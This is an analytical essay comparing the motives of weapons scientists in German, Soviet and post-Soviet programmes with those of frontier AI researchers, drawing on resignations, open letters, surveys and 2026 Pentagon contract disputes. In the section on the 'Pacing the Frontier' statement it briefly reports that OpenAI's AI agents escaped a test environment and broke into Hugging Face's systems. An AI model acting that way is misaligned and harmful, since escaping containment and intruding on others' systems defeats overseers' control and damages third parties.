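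The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture by Ball, reports that 21 per cent said they would. The figure was 12 per cent among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among those who never had. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing as the rest.

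A Russian who would go to Iran or North Korea is not trying to get ahead of an enemy of Russia, so fear of a rival can't explain these answers. Money is the obvious explanation, but the question was about working in one's own field, which many respondents could barely do at home. A chemist who had no reagents there might go abroad for the salary or for the chance to do chemistry again.

The difference between 12 and 25 per cent may also exaggerate the grants' effect. Scientists competed for them, so the winners probably had better prospects and fewer reasons to leave anyway. Comparing winners with rejected applicants would be fairer, but the lecture grouped rejected applicants with people who had never applied. However, in an abstract with the same title, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball and Gerber report that Russian grants had no such effect. This counts against the objection,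 because Russian committees presumably also chose the better scientists. Russian grants were smaller, which fits the view that the money mattered.

The respondents knew the survey was meant to evaluate Western aid, and those living on Western grants had good reason to give reassuring answers. Respondents who said they would consider a job might also never have taken it.

A more serious limit is that the respondents, according to the later paper, worked at open institutes, which did civilian as well as military research. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) calls them weapons of mass destruction scientists in its abstract. The atomic energy ministry refused access to its own institutes. In 2004 Gerber and Ball gained access to eleven closed biological institutes, but they had to let employees interview their colleagues. They left those interviews out of the 2008 paper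 because they could not tell how reliable the answers were.

The scientists' answers about morality depended on how the researchers asked. In earlier focus groups, physicists with Western funding were uneasy when asked about social responsibility. One group compared a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever clients will pay for, and another participant said the question was a joke in a country where people were stealing billions. In the survey, most respondents accepted a responsibility for how others used their work and a duty to put Russia's interests above their own. The focus groups included few physicists, who were talking in front of colleagues, and it is easy to profess a sense of duty in a survey. In any case, after a decade of poverty, most Russian scientists still did not even say that they would work for such states.

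### Whether one motive is ever enough

Every state that builds weapons pays its scientists and tells them about an enemy, so no whole programme isolates a single motive, though the cases of individual scientists sometimes come close.

Fascination explains these programmes poorly. German physicists had ample freedom and no great fear of a rival bomb, and they used that freedom to study other things. Sakharov's love of theory led him to refuse weapons work until others decided for him. Curiosity made scientists keener and better at the work once they were doing it, but it never led them to a weapon in these programmes without a state that wanted one. One fair objection is that the Germans had not seen the sweet solution, and that there is no comparable case of physicists who had.

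Fear of a rival explains why scientists started better than why they continued. It set Frisch, Peierls and Wheeler to work, but those were single decisions. No long programme covered here ran on fear alone, and the Soviet biologists, who faced the most doubtful threat, also had some of the best pay and laboratories in the country.

The biologists' case also shows that a threat need not be real to keep scientists at work. Their false belief in an American programme motivated them as well as a true one would have for nearly twenty years, because secrecy prevented them from checking it. Landau's conduct suggests that fear of the police could also be enough, at least for one man.

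The table describes each programme as most of its scientists seem to have seen it.

| Programme | The rival | The problem | Pay, privilege and coercion | What the scientists did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium project, 1939–45 | A wartime enemy, but they thought themselves ahead | Gripping in principle; a bomb looked out of reach | Exemption from military service; danger in promising too much | Studied reactors and neutrons and did not press for a bomb |
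| Soviet nuclear weapons, from 1945 | The United States, which was ahead | Absorbing, above all for the hydrogen bomb | Houses, cars and honours; fear of the secret police | Mostly worked hard; Landau stopped once Stalin was dead |
| Soviet biological weapons, after 1972 | A secret American programme that did not exist | Absorbing for laboratory scientists | High pay and status; strict secrecy | Built a vast programme; Alibek left in 1992 for several reasons |
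| Russian science after 1991 | None that was clear | Still interesting, but with little money for research | Very low salaries; Western grants for some | Many left science; about a fifth would consider working for states such as Iran |

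## Why AI researchers say they stay, and what their conduct shows

Most of what we know about weapons scientists' motives comes from accounts they gave after they had finished the weapon. Many AI researchers at the frontier labs explain their motives in public while still doing the work, without the long delay that makes Los Alamos memoirs hard to use. But they have jobs and often company shares at stake, and their audience includes regulators and investors.

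### Curiosity, hope and money

By 2023, when he left Google, Hinton had stopped quoting Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark, but he still thinks curiosity drives the work. "Researchers are interested in solving problems that have their curiosity," he told Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, a version of which ran in August 2025. He said they start by asking how to make a computer recognise things in images or generate convincing videos, not by asking about the future of humanity. He thinks the companies' owners want short-term profits.

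Hinton knows AI research very well, but he now watches the labs from outside. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier labs. All seven took seriously the idea of AI systems that improve themselves and said that colleagues regularly discussed it. One was impressed that the leaders brought up the dangers unprompted. Hinton may be right about what attracts people to AI research, but staff at these labs do think about where it might lead.

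AI researchers talk openly about catastrophe, whereas the weapons designers at Livermore each supposed that their colleagues never thought about the ethics of the work. Silence may have helped to keep those designers in their jobs, but most AI researchers stay too, despite their openness.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has tried to find out why. She sat down with researchers at the labs, some of them friends and others strangers, and asked each for about an hour what they thought AI would do to the world. All of it was off the record. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost everyone had none, because they expected so many jobs to disappear. She told Qureshi (2026), in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, that they had several reasons for building it anyway:

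- Many believe that AI could cure all diseases and make everyone rich, and that this would justify the harm along the way.
- Many believe that somebody will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) whatever they do, and that they can best influence the result from the frontier.
- Some want money, because they expect a "permanent underclass" and would like to keep themselves and their families out of it.

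Mills argues that people choose reasons that suit their audience. If so, researchers should answer more frankly in an anonymous conversation than in a post under their own names, and the admission about money suggests that they did. But Sun picked her subjects informally and gives no numbers, so we can't tell whether the third reason motivates one researcher in ten or most of them.

Sun's list doesn't include curiosity, perhaps because she asked about AI's effects and not about what people enjoy. But an influential figure in the field told her that he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. That is a purer fascination than anything Oppenheimer admitted to, though Sun doesn't think such indifference is common in the labs.

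Believing that "somebody will build it" is also not quite the same as fearing a rival. Frisch and Peierls thought that Hitler would do something terrible with a bomb and that Britain would not. A researcher can think superintelligence is inevitable without believing that anyone else would handle it worse. If the result will be the same whoever builds it, its inevitability is no reason to work on it, though it does make the researcher feel less responsible for doing so.

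### A resignation and two replies

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage that produces the base model behind systems like Claude, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

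Two people who had stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, posted that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers, who would misuse the technology or build it less safely.

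Marks gave a different reason for his own choice, saying he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes this will make extinction less likely. He may well be right about both himself and the others, but people can usually see their colleagues' salaries and deadlines more easily than their moral motives. The Livermore designers also thought better of their own motives than of their colleagues', and Coxon's account of OpenAI's staff follows the same pattern.

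Critics say the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from newcomers. Sun says the labs spent about five years stressing the risks partly to recruit talent and investors. If so, saying "this could kill everyone" is acceptable inside a frontier lab, and is weaker evidence of sincerity there than it would be in an ordinary company. But Coxon is hard to explain this way, because he gave up shares in Anthropic when he left.

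Huamani (2026) writes that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing with each other while both try to stay ahead of Chinese companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI in 2021, and Coxon had worked at both, whereas no physicist moved from Heisenberg's institute to Los Alamos in the middle of the war. AI researchers therefore know their American rivals far better than Compton knew the Germans, and they have less excuse for guessing. And if the staff of several labs each believe that theirs is the most responsible, most of them are mistaken.

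They know less about China. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just want to use AI to make money. This is one person's impression from 2025, and a company can overtake its competitors without aiming for superintelligence. But it is a reason to ask how much of the fear of China is based on knowledge. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "maybe excessive paranoia" about both OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

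### The case for staying

The argument for staying deserves to be put as strongly as possible, because many thoughtful people accept it while believing that their industry may kill everyone. It goes roughly like this:

1. Several companies and at least two countries can build very powerful AI, and no one of them can stop the rest.
2. If a careful company stops, the less careful ones continue, and one of them sets the standard for everyone.
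3. Researchers can study the dangers of the most capable models only if they have access to them. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* gives this as Anthropic's stated reason for continuing.
4. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. So far as there is a plan, according to Marks, it is to make models good enough at this work to align their successors better than people can align today's.
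5. A researcher who resigns therefore removes one worried person from the place where worried people can do most good.

This is a good argument for someone in Marks's position. If he left, Anthropic would train its next model anyway, with one fewer person checking it. Rotblat could not have made the same argument at Los Alamos, because no team there had the job of stopping the bomb from destroying its makers.

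The argument is weaker for those who make the models more capable, as Coxon did. They have to believe that it is good for their company to be ahead, and that their work does not make the race more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful lab would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it reached superintelligence first, and a careless lab a 20 per cent chance. If they are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 15 per cent. A brilliant team raises the careful lab's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, which cuts the risk to 14.5 per cent. But suppose the careless lab speeds up in response, leaving everyone less time to make the systems safe. If that adds just one percentage point to each lab's chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk rises to 15.5 per cent, which is higher than it was before the team's work.

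A researcher who works on capabilities out of fear of a worse rival needs to know how much better his lab is than the others and how strongly they respond to it. Neither is easy to measure. Critics of Anthropic argue that its early researchers sped up the whole field while believing they were making it safer. Its defenders can answer that the other labs would have gone nearly as fast without those researchers, which may be true.

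Safety researchers make a company more attractive to cautious recruits and more acceptable to regulators. Someone who worries about AI can now join a lab because of that worry. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude. Such moves may do some good, but they also let labs recruit from among the people most likely to object to their work.

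### Asking for a slowdown and carrying on

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the frontier labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A copy of the statement made on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) lists 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

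The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Marks, who signed, says that many lab staff "desperately want to slow down".

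The seventy comments signers left suggest both men are right about some people. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing down could do more harm than good if governments did it badly, and signed so that somebody would plan it properly.

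About twenty of the comments mention a race or competitive pressure. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a race towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, and compared that explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Alex Zhao thought that the American labs could probably reach an agreement with each other, and that competition with China was the larger danger. Swante Scholz worried that his own employer, Google, was making the race worse.

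None of the seventy gives interest in the work or the pay as a reason for carrying on. This is only weak evidence that neither matters, because the signers were addressing a government and citing either would not have helped their case. Few of them say directly why they stay. Instead, they explain why their companies can't stop, and leave readers to infer that the same reason applies to them.

Signing was also fairly safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that both companies endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. This led to a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic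 were secretly behind the statement, although Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, so some presumably thought that signing could hurt them.

Everyone at Wilson's Los Alamos meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" also went back to work, but they had found a reason to hurry, whereas the signers of 2026 called for a way to slow down.

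The signers who ask for a slowdown and keep building may be sincere. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would be safer if all the labs slowed down, but each lab loses by slowing down alone. A sincere person in that position would both ask for a slowdown and keep building. Their position could instead be what game theorists call an assurance game. The table ranks the outcomes for a single lab in each game.

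| Outcome for the lab | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both it and its rival slow down | Second best | Best |
| It continues and its rival slows down | Best | Second best |
| Both continue | Third | Third |
| It slows down and its rival continues | Worst | Worst |

In both games, a lab that expects its rival to continue will continue. If the rival stops, a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would break the agreement and race ahead, while a lab in an assurance game would be glad to stop too. If the signers fear AI as much as they say, they should be in an assurance game, and proof that the others had slowed down would be nearly enough to make them slow down too. Several comments are consistent with this. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in every lab, and in China, saw that the others wanted it too.

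A researcher who simply loves the work could have signed the statement just as easily. It would not interrupt his research unless two hostile governments agreed on something difficult, and it gave him a good answer for anyone who asked how he could carry on. The race would be a justification he adopted later, even if everything he said about it was true. Until an agreement exists, he behaves exactly like a colleague who stays only out of fear of a worse rival. If a verified slowdown came, that colleague should be relieved, while the researcher who loves the work would be more likely to argue about the thresholds or look for interesting work that the rules did not cover.

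The argument about competition also applies much better to companies than to individuals. OpenAI might lose its lead if it stopped training models for a year, but one engineer who moves to safety research or university teaching does not give a rival the lead. She may say that her leaving would change nothing, and she is probably right, but then she can't also claim that she stays to keep a worse rival from winning. Unless she is one of the few whose work makes a real difference, she must have other reasons for staying.

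The companies' conduct that summer shows a little more than the statement does. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done, so a lab can slow down by itself for a short time. But on 28 August, a month after Pachocki signed, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one. In early September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had made its systems safe enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Perhaps he lacked the power to delay the new model, or expected to learn from it how to make such systems safer. We would also expect this sequence if the wish to slow down was sincere but weaker than the pressure to compete.

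### What leaving costs

Coxon had also signed the statement in July, and in September he took a step that required more sacrifice. For him, at least, signing was not a substitute for acting.

Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which takes six months of employment. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably owned their shares by then. By the earlier tests, neither the prospect of money nor the race was enough to keep him. The race was as intense when he left as when he arrived, and the technical problem had not become dull. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry altogether.

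Coxon's resignation is limited evidence. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which was preparing a stock market offering that could value it at over a trillion dollars, so he could probably afford to resign. After four months he had few ties to his new colleagues. He also thought the fear of rivals was exaggerated, so his resignation is a poor test of whether that fear keeps people who believe in it at work. Others had left before him. Fortune (2026) counts at least four similar warnings since 2023 from more senior people. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* reports. That sounds more like Rotblat's frightened colleagues than his curious ones, though the letter gave few specifics.

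It is hard to separate money from researchers' other reasons for staying, and high pay alone does not prove that pay keeps them. All the frontier labs compete for the same few people, so a researcher who leaves one can expect to be paid well at another. Money therefore better explains why researchers stay in the industry than why they stay at a particular company.

Choices between labs would be more revealing. If a researcher turns down a much larger offer from a rival, he is staying for some reason other than current pay, though that reason might be shares he expects to rise. If researchers fear careless competitors, they should move mostly to the lab they think most careful and seldom to one they distrust. Anthropic's founders made such a move when they left OpenAI, and Coxon did too, by his own description of the two companies. People who follow colleagues should move in groups. Anthropic's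 founders also did this, so we can't tell from their departure whether the mission or their colleagues mattered more to them.

A retention figure alone would be ambiguous for the same reason. A lab might keep nine in ten of its researchers because they believe in it, because they like each other, or because their shares have not yet vested. The timing of departures is a better clue. If money keeps them, resignations should be rare just before a vesting date and common just after it, a pattern that commitment to the mission would not explain.

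The stock market offerings could test this on a much larger scale. Nolan reports that Anthropic's valuation could approach two trillion dollars. Once employees can sell their shares, many will be rich enough never to work again, while the rivals and the technical problems will be unchanged. This would be like the threat-removal test, except that the need to earn money would be removed instead of the enemy. Lock-up periods and new share grants will make the result harder to interpret, and some people may leave because they are tired.

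Companionship is easier to find in what people say than in what they do. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it "a real privilege and honor" that many people he had looked up to at maths camp now work at OpenAI. A former employee, quoted by Willison (2025), said OpenAI had "started like Los Alamos", with scientists and tinkerers working at the cutting edge. He wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that he had left without any personal drama behind the decision and was "deeply conflicted" about it. He evidently left something he valued, and he doesn't mention a rival in either passage.

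Colleagues can also make caution embarrassing. Sun says that "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in disaster, is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and that this steers impressionable young people away from safety work. Technical safety researchers seem to suffer less from it, partly because pioneers such as Hinton share their worries. Few people would say that they chose a career to avoid the label, but they may be wrong about what influenced them, as Latané and Darley's subjects were when they denied that the people around them had made any difference.

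### How many researchers share these fears

Fear of what a rival might do with superintelligence can only motivate people who think superintelligence is coming. Judging by the largest survey of the field, most AI researchers have other worries. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited nearly 100,000 people who had published papers on AI and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked what one thing worried them most, about 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparable. Criminal and other malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent. Only 0.2 per cent named international competition or conflict.

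O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents for their single greatest worry, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in twenty could still answer "misinformation". The typical respondent in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, put the chance at about that level. O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2024, before AI agents did much of the labs' programming, and 77 per cent of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Their survey provides a good deal of evidence about AI researchers in general but very little about the few thousand who build the most capable models.

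Field and colleagues asked a different group and got a very different answer. Twenty of their 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. They had invited 182 people who had published on the subject or worked at frontier labs, and only 25 agreed to talk. In this small sample, the lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

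The gap has at least two possible explanations. Lab researchers may know more. One said that people inside the labs had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false, and AI's progress since 2025 has supported their view. But interviewees also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs, where leaders encourage them to talk about these scenarios and investors reward large promises. An academic who raises the same ideas risks looking like a crackpot. At Livermore, too, belief in deterrence grew among people whose employer depended on it. The AI researchers' belief may be true, but the labs could still be strengthening it for reasons unrelated to its truth.

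Belief that the technology is inevitable is much more common than fear of extinction. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely to worry about existential risk, but also much more likely to think AI should be developed as quickly as possible. This combination makes more sense if many of those who expect the technology also look forward to it, as Sun's interviews suggest, than if they see its inevitability mainly as a warning.

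### When AI does the interesting part

AI researchers, unlike any weapons scientist, are building something that is taking over their own work. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining there, wrote in his comment on the July statement that the models did more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud, who was writing his own code a year earlier, now gives instructions to Claude, which tests his ideas faster than he ever could.

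Technical fascination combines interest in the problem with the wish to see whether the solution works, and automation separates the two. Feynman and his friends had to do the calculations themselves before they could watch the explosion. With automation, a researcher who loves solving problems may lose the best ones to machines, much as Livermore's designers lost their nuclear tests in 1992. The job is better than ever for someone who mainly wants to see what happens, because results arrive faster and are more surprising.

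For now, automation may make the work more enjoyable. Fifteen of Field and colleagues' interviewees distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. If that is right, a researcher like Cloud has lost the tedious part of his work and kept the part he would call his own. Joseph's remark about experiment design suggests that this division may not last. Neither man complained of boredom, but people are unlikely to mention boredom in a statement about the safety of civilisation.

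The three views of motive predict different responses as AI takes over more of the work. People who stay out of fear of a rival should care little whether they or Claude write the code. Those who love solving problems should begin to leave, perhaps for fields where people still do the thinking. Those who stay for money should become more determined to stay, since a researcher who expects to become unnecessary has only a few years left to earn. In six of Field and colleagues' interviews, people worried about losing their jobs or relevance. "You become irrelevant," one professor said of researchers at companies whose AI can improve itself.

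## What would keep researchers inside a secret AI project

No public study describes the staff of a secret national AI project, and outsiders cannot tell whether one already exists. Every claim about what would keep researchers in one is therefore an inference from people in similar jobs, and some claims are little better than guesses. Weapons contractors and intelligence officers live with secrecy, but most of them do older and slower work. AI researchers whose companies took on classified military contracts in 2026 do closer work, but they can still resign and tell a newspaper why.

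### How secrecy would change each motive

A secret project could offer researchers more computing power than any company has, and models that nobody outside the project is allowed to use. But staff at the frontier labs already work with unreleased models, so this would be a strong attraction only if the government also limited what companies could train. Researchers who stayed because the technical problem interested them would then have nowhere better to go, since the project would be the only place to do the most advanced work.

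Compartmentalization would weaken technical fascination as a reason to stay. A researcher might improve one step of a training run without ever learning whether the solution worked or what the finished model could do. Los Alamos held its weekly Colloquium partly to keep up morale. A secret AI project might have less need for such meetings if AI agents ran most of the experiments, because only a few people would have to understand the whole project. Those few would have some of the most absorbing jobs in the field, while many of the others might be bored.

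GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office on the agency that oversees the US nuclear weapons sites, quotes a contractor who could match competitors' base salaries but not their bonuses and stock options. This would be a much bigger handicap for a secret AI project, because an AI researcher's shares may be worth far more than the salary. The effect would depend on who ran the project. Outside organisations have run the weapons sites under contract since the Manhattan Project, and if an AI company ran the secret project this way, its staff might keep their shares. If the government bought the shares instead, paying for them all at once would make many of the staff rich and remove one of their reasons to stay, so a government that understood this would probably pay in instalments.

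A researcher who cannot publish also has less to show an outside employer each year, as staff at Los Alamos and Sandia found. He would depend on his clearance too. RAND, a research organisation, describes a single set of guidelines that agencies across the US government use to decide who may see classified information, so a researcher who lost his clearance in one place would probably lose his chance of secret work anywhere. Neither problem would matter much while private AI companies were hiring, since they want his skills more than most employers want a warhead designer's, but both would matter a great deal if the government had made all the advanced work secret.

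The same rules would bring staff closer together. According to ClearanceJobs (2012), secure working areas and the lack of social media made it harder for the weapons sites to recruit. People who accepted such conditions would probably form close ties, as the designers at Livermore did, and would have fewer outside friends to discuss doubts with.

The project's researchers would also be an unusual group from the start. Only US citizens can get the high-level clearance that nuclear weapons work requires. An American AI project with the same rule would exclude every foreign researcher at the frontier labs, and anyone who disliked the project could decline to apply. Many of its staff might then stay because the people most likely to leave had never joined.

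Secrecy would also change what staff know about a foreign rival, because much of it would come from official briefings. These might leave them better informed about China than researchers at the frontier labs are now, and such information can lead people to leave. Rotblat left Los Alamos because of intelligence that Chadwick passed on. But the organisation that wanted staff to stay would choose what they saw, as happened with the Soviet biologists.

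Even the people who write intelligence assessments sometimes distrust the finished product. In a 2015 survey at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, more than 65 per cent of respondents believed that their analysis had been suppressed or distorted because of editorial disagreement, politics or a conflict with the established view (The Intercept, 2024). The true figure may be lower, because writers often think an editor has spoiled their work. But an AI researcher who read only the final briefing would be unlikely to notice what was missing.

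### What the weapons sites know about why people leave

Most people who take classified jobs are still in them a year later. The contractors that GAO studied employed about 55,000 people. At most sites, between 5.3 and just over 12 per cent left each year from 2018 to 2023, and the rate in 2023 was around 8 per cent. The Star's *US spy agency risks talent exodus amid morale slump, Trump fears* (2017) reported that a little under 6 per cent of the roughly 36,000 employees at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, were leaving each year. That rate had been rising since 2009.

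If 8 per cent of a group leave every year, about two-thirds of the original members remain after five years. The weapons sites lose staff at about the same rate as the federal government as a whole, so their retention is weak evidence that secrecy holds people. Private employers in roughly similar fields lose 58 to 65 per cent a year, but the comparison is poor because that figure includes seasonal and temporary workers. One weapons contractor's own rate more than doubled, to about 25 per cent, when it counted temporary staff. Retirements make up between a quarter and over half of departures from the weapons sites, and a new AI project with a young staff would have few of those.

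The reasons people leave are harder to find. Contractors carry out exit surveys, but GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees them, did not collect the results. A companion GAO report found that the agency did not systematically analyse why its own federal staff left either. Managers cited pay, location and the difficulty of working from home, but they were also asking the agency to approve better pay and benefits, so they had good reason to stress problems that money could solve. They may also never have heard about physicists' moral doubts.

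The timing of departures from the weapons sites is a rough test of whether fear of a rival kept people there. If it did, fewer should have left as the threat grew. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), drawing on official reviews from 2022 and 2023, describes the United States as facing two major nuclear powers for the first time in its history. But departures rose in 2021 and 2022, to over 10 per cent, and fell in 2023 after the agency allowed a special pay rise.

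Agency officials credit the pay rise for the fall in departures, perhaps too much, because departures across the American economy also rose after the pandemic and fell in 2023. The figures cover machinists and accountants as well as weapons designers. Still, there is no sign in them that a more dangerous world kept people from taking a better offer.

### Classified work at the AI companies in 2026

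Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms forbade the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The quarrel that followed was over those two limits, since Anthropic was willing to do other military work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from a court's opinion:

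- **January 2026.** Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), orders it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- **24 February.** Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refuses on the 26th.
- **3 March.** Hegseth formally declares Claude a "supply chain risk". Three days later, the department orders its removal within 180 days.
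- **25 September.** A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the decision by two votes to one.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a judge in California ruled against the government in a parallel case that summer. In the Washington case, the majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military tasks. A government that worries about a supplier's scruples would probably also check for them when choosing staff for a secret project.

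Employees of Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's competitors, took its side in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own companies to refuse the same two uses. By 28 February, 573 current employees of Google and 93 of OpenAI had signed (*Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns*, 2026). The total later reached nearly a thousand (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The signatories accused the department of playing on each company's fear that the others would give in. They argued, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Compartmentalization would keep the staff of a secret project from knowing where others stand.

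The letter did not keep the companies united for long. OpenAI at first agreed to "all lawful purposes" and promised added protections only after a backlash, according to Futurism's *Open Season*. Fortune (2026) reported that by May, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, and only Anthropic had refused.

Google signed its military deal despite employees' objections. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent it, and more than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to fight for them (Turner, 2026, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). Two years earlier, 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the staff, had signed a letter against military contracts (Nover, *Deep conflict at DeepMind*). In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company's chief executive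 to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge because the military's classified networks are cut off from the internet (ICTbusiness, *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*).

Five people at these companies resigned publicly over the contracts:

| Who left | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Head of robotics, OpenAI | The company rushed the deal without defining safeguards |
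| Alex Turner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | The deal had no binding limits |
| René Mayrhofer | Director, Google | Management had "lost its moral compass" |
| Andreas Kirsch | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Google had too little oversight of military uses |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, Google DeepMind | She opposed the company's work for the American and Israeli militaries |

TechCrunch's *OpenAI robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski quits in response to Pentagon deal* gives Kalinowski's reasons, and Collins (2026) covers Mayrhofer's resignation in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. The true number of resignations is higher than the table shows, since the BBC spoke to several people who had left DeepMind or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). But even if all four Google employees in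 the table had signed the April letter, they would be fewer than one in a hundred signers. The signers had not promised to resign. Many people who oppose a use of their work seem to keep working after they lose the argument.

None of the five resigned because a rival had dropped out. Like Coxon, they left despite the race, in their case because they disliked how the military might use their work. Turner reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, defended the change in policy by saying the company had to work with governments so that democratic values would win. Turner replied that, even if this is right, Google could have supplied its technology for some uses and refused others. The threat from a rival may be a reason to build a system but not to accept every condition the customer sets.

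Turner also explains why he staked his plan on Dean instead of a large group. He thought that if several senior people threatened to leave together, the company could offer a few of them $15 million bonuses, and the rest would stay because they would not know whether their colleagues would hold firm. His guess is untested, but secrecy would make such a group even harder to form. Turner admits that he was already thinking of leaving in February and would probably have stayed only a few more months without the deal. Dean left Google in August, though nothing public connects his departure with the contract.

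Retention figures can include people who have already stopped working. Liguori told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that DeepMind had been a "dream company". She stopped work the day after the classified deal became public in April, using sick leave and holiday, but did not resign until October, so a count of employees would still have included her for about six months.

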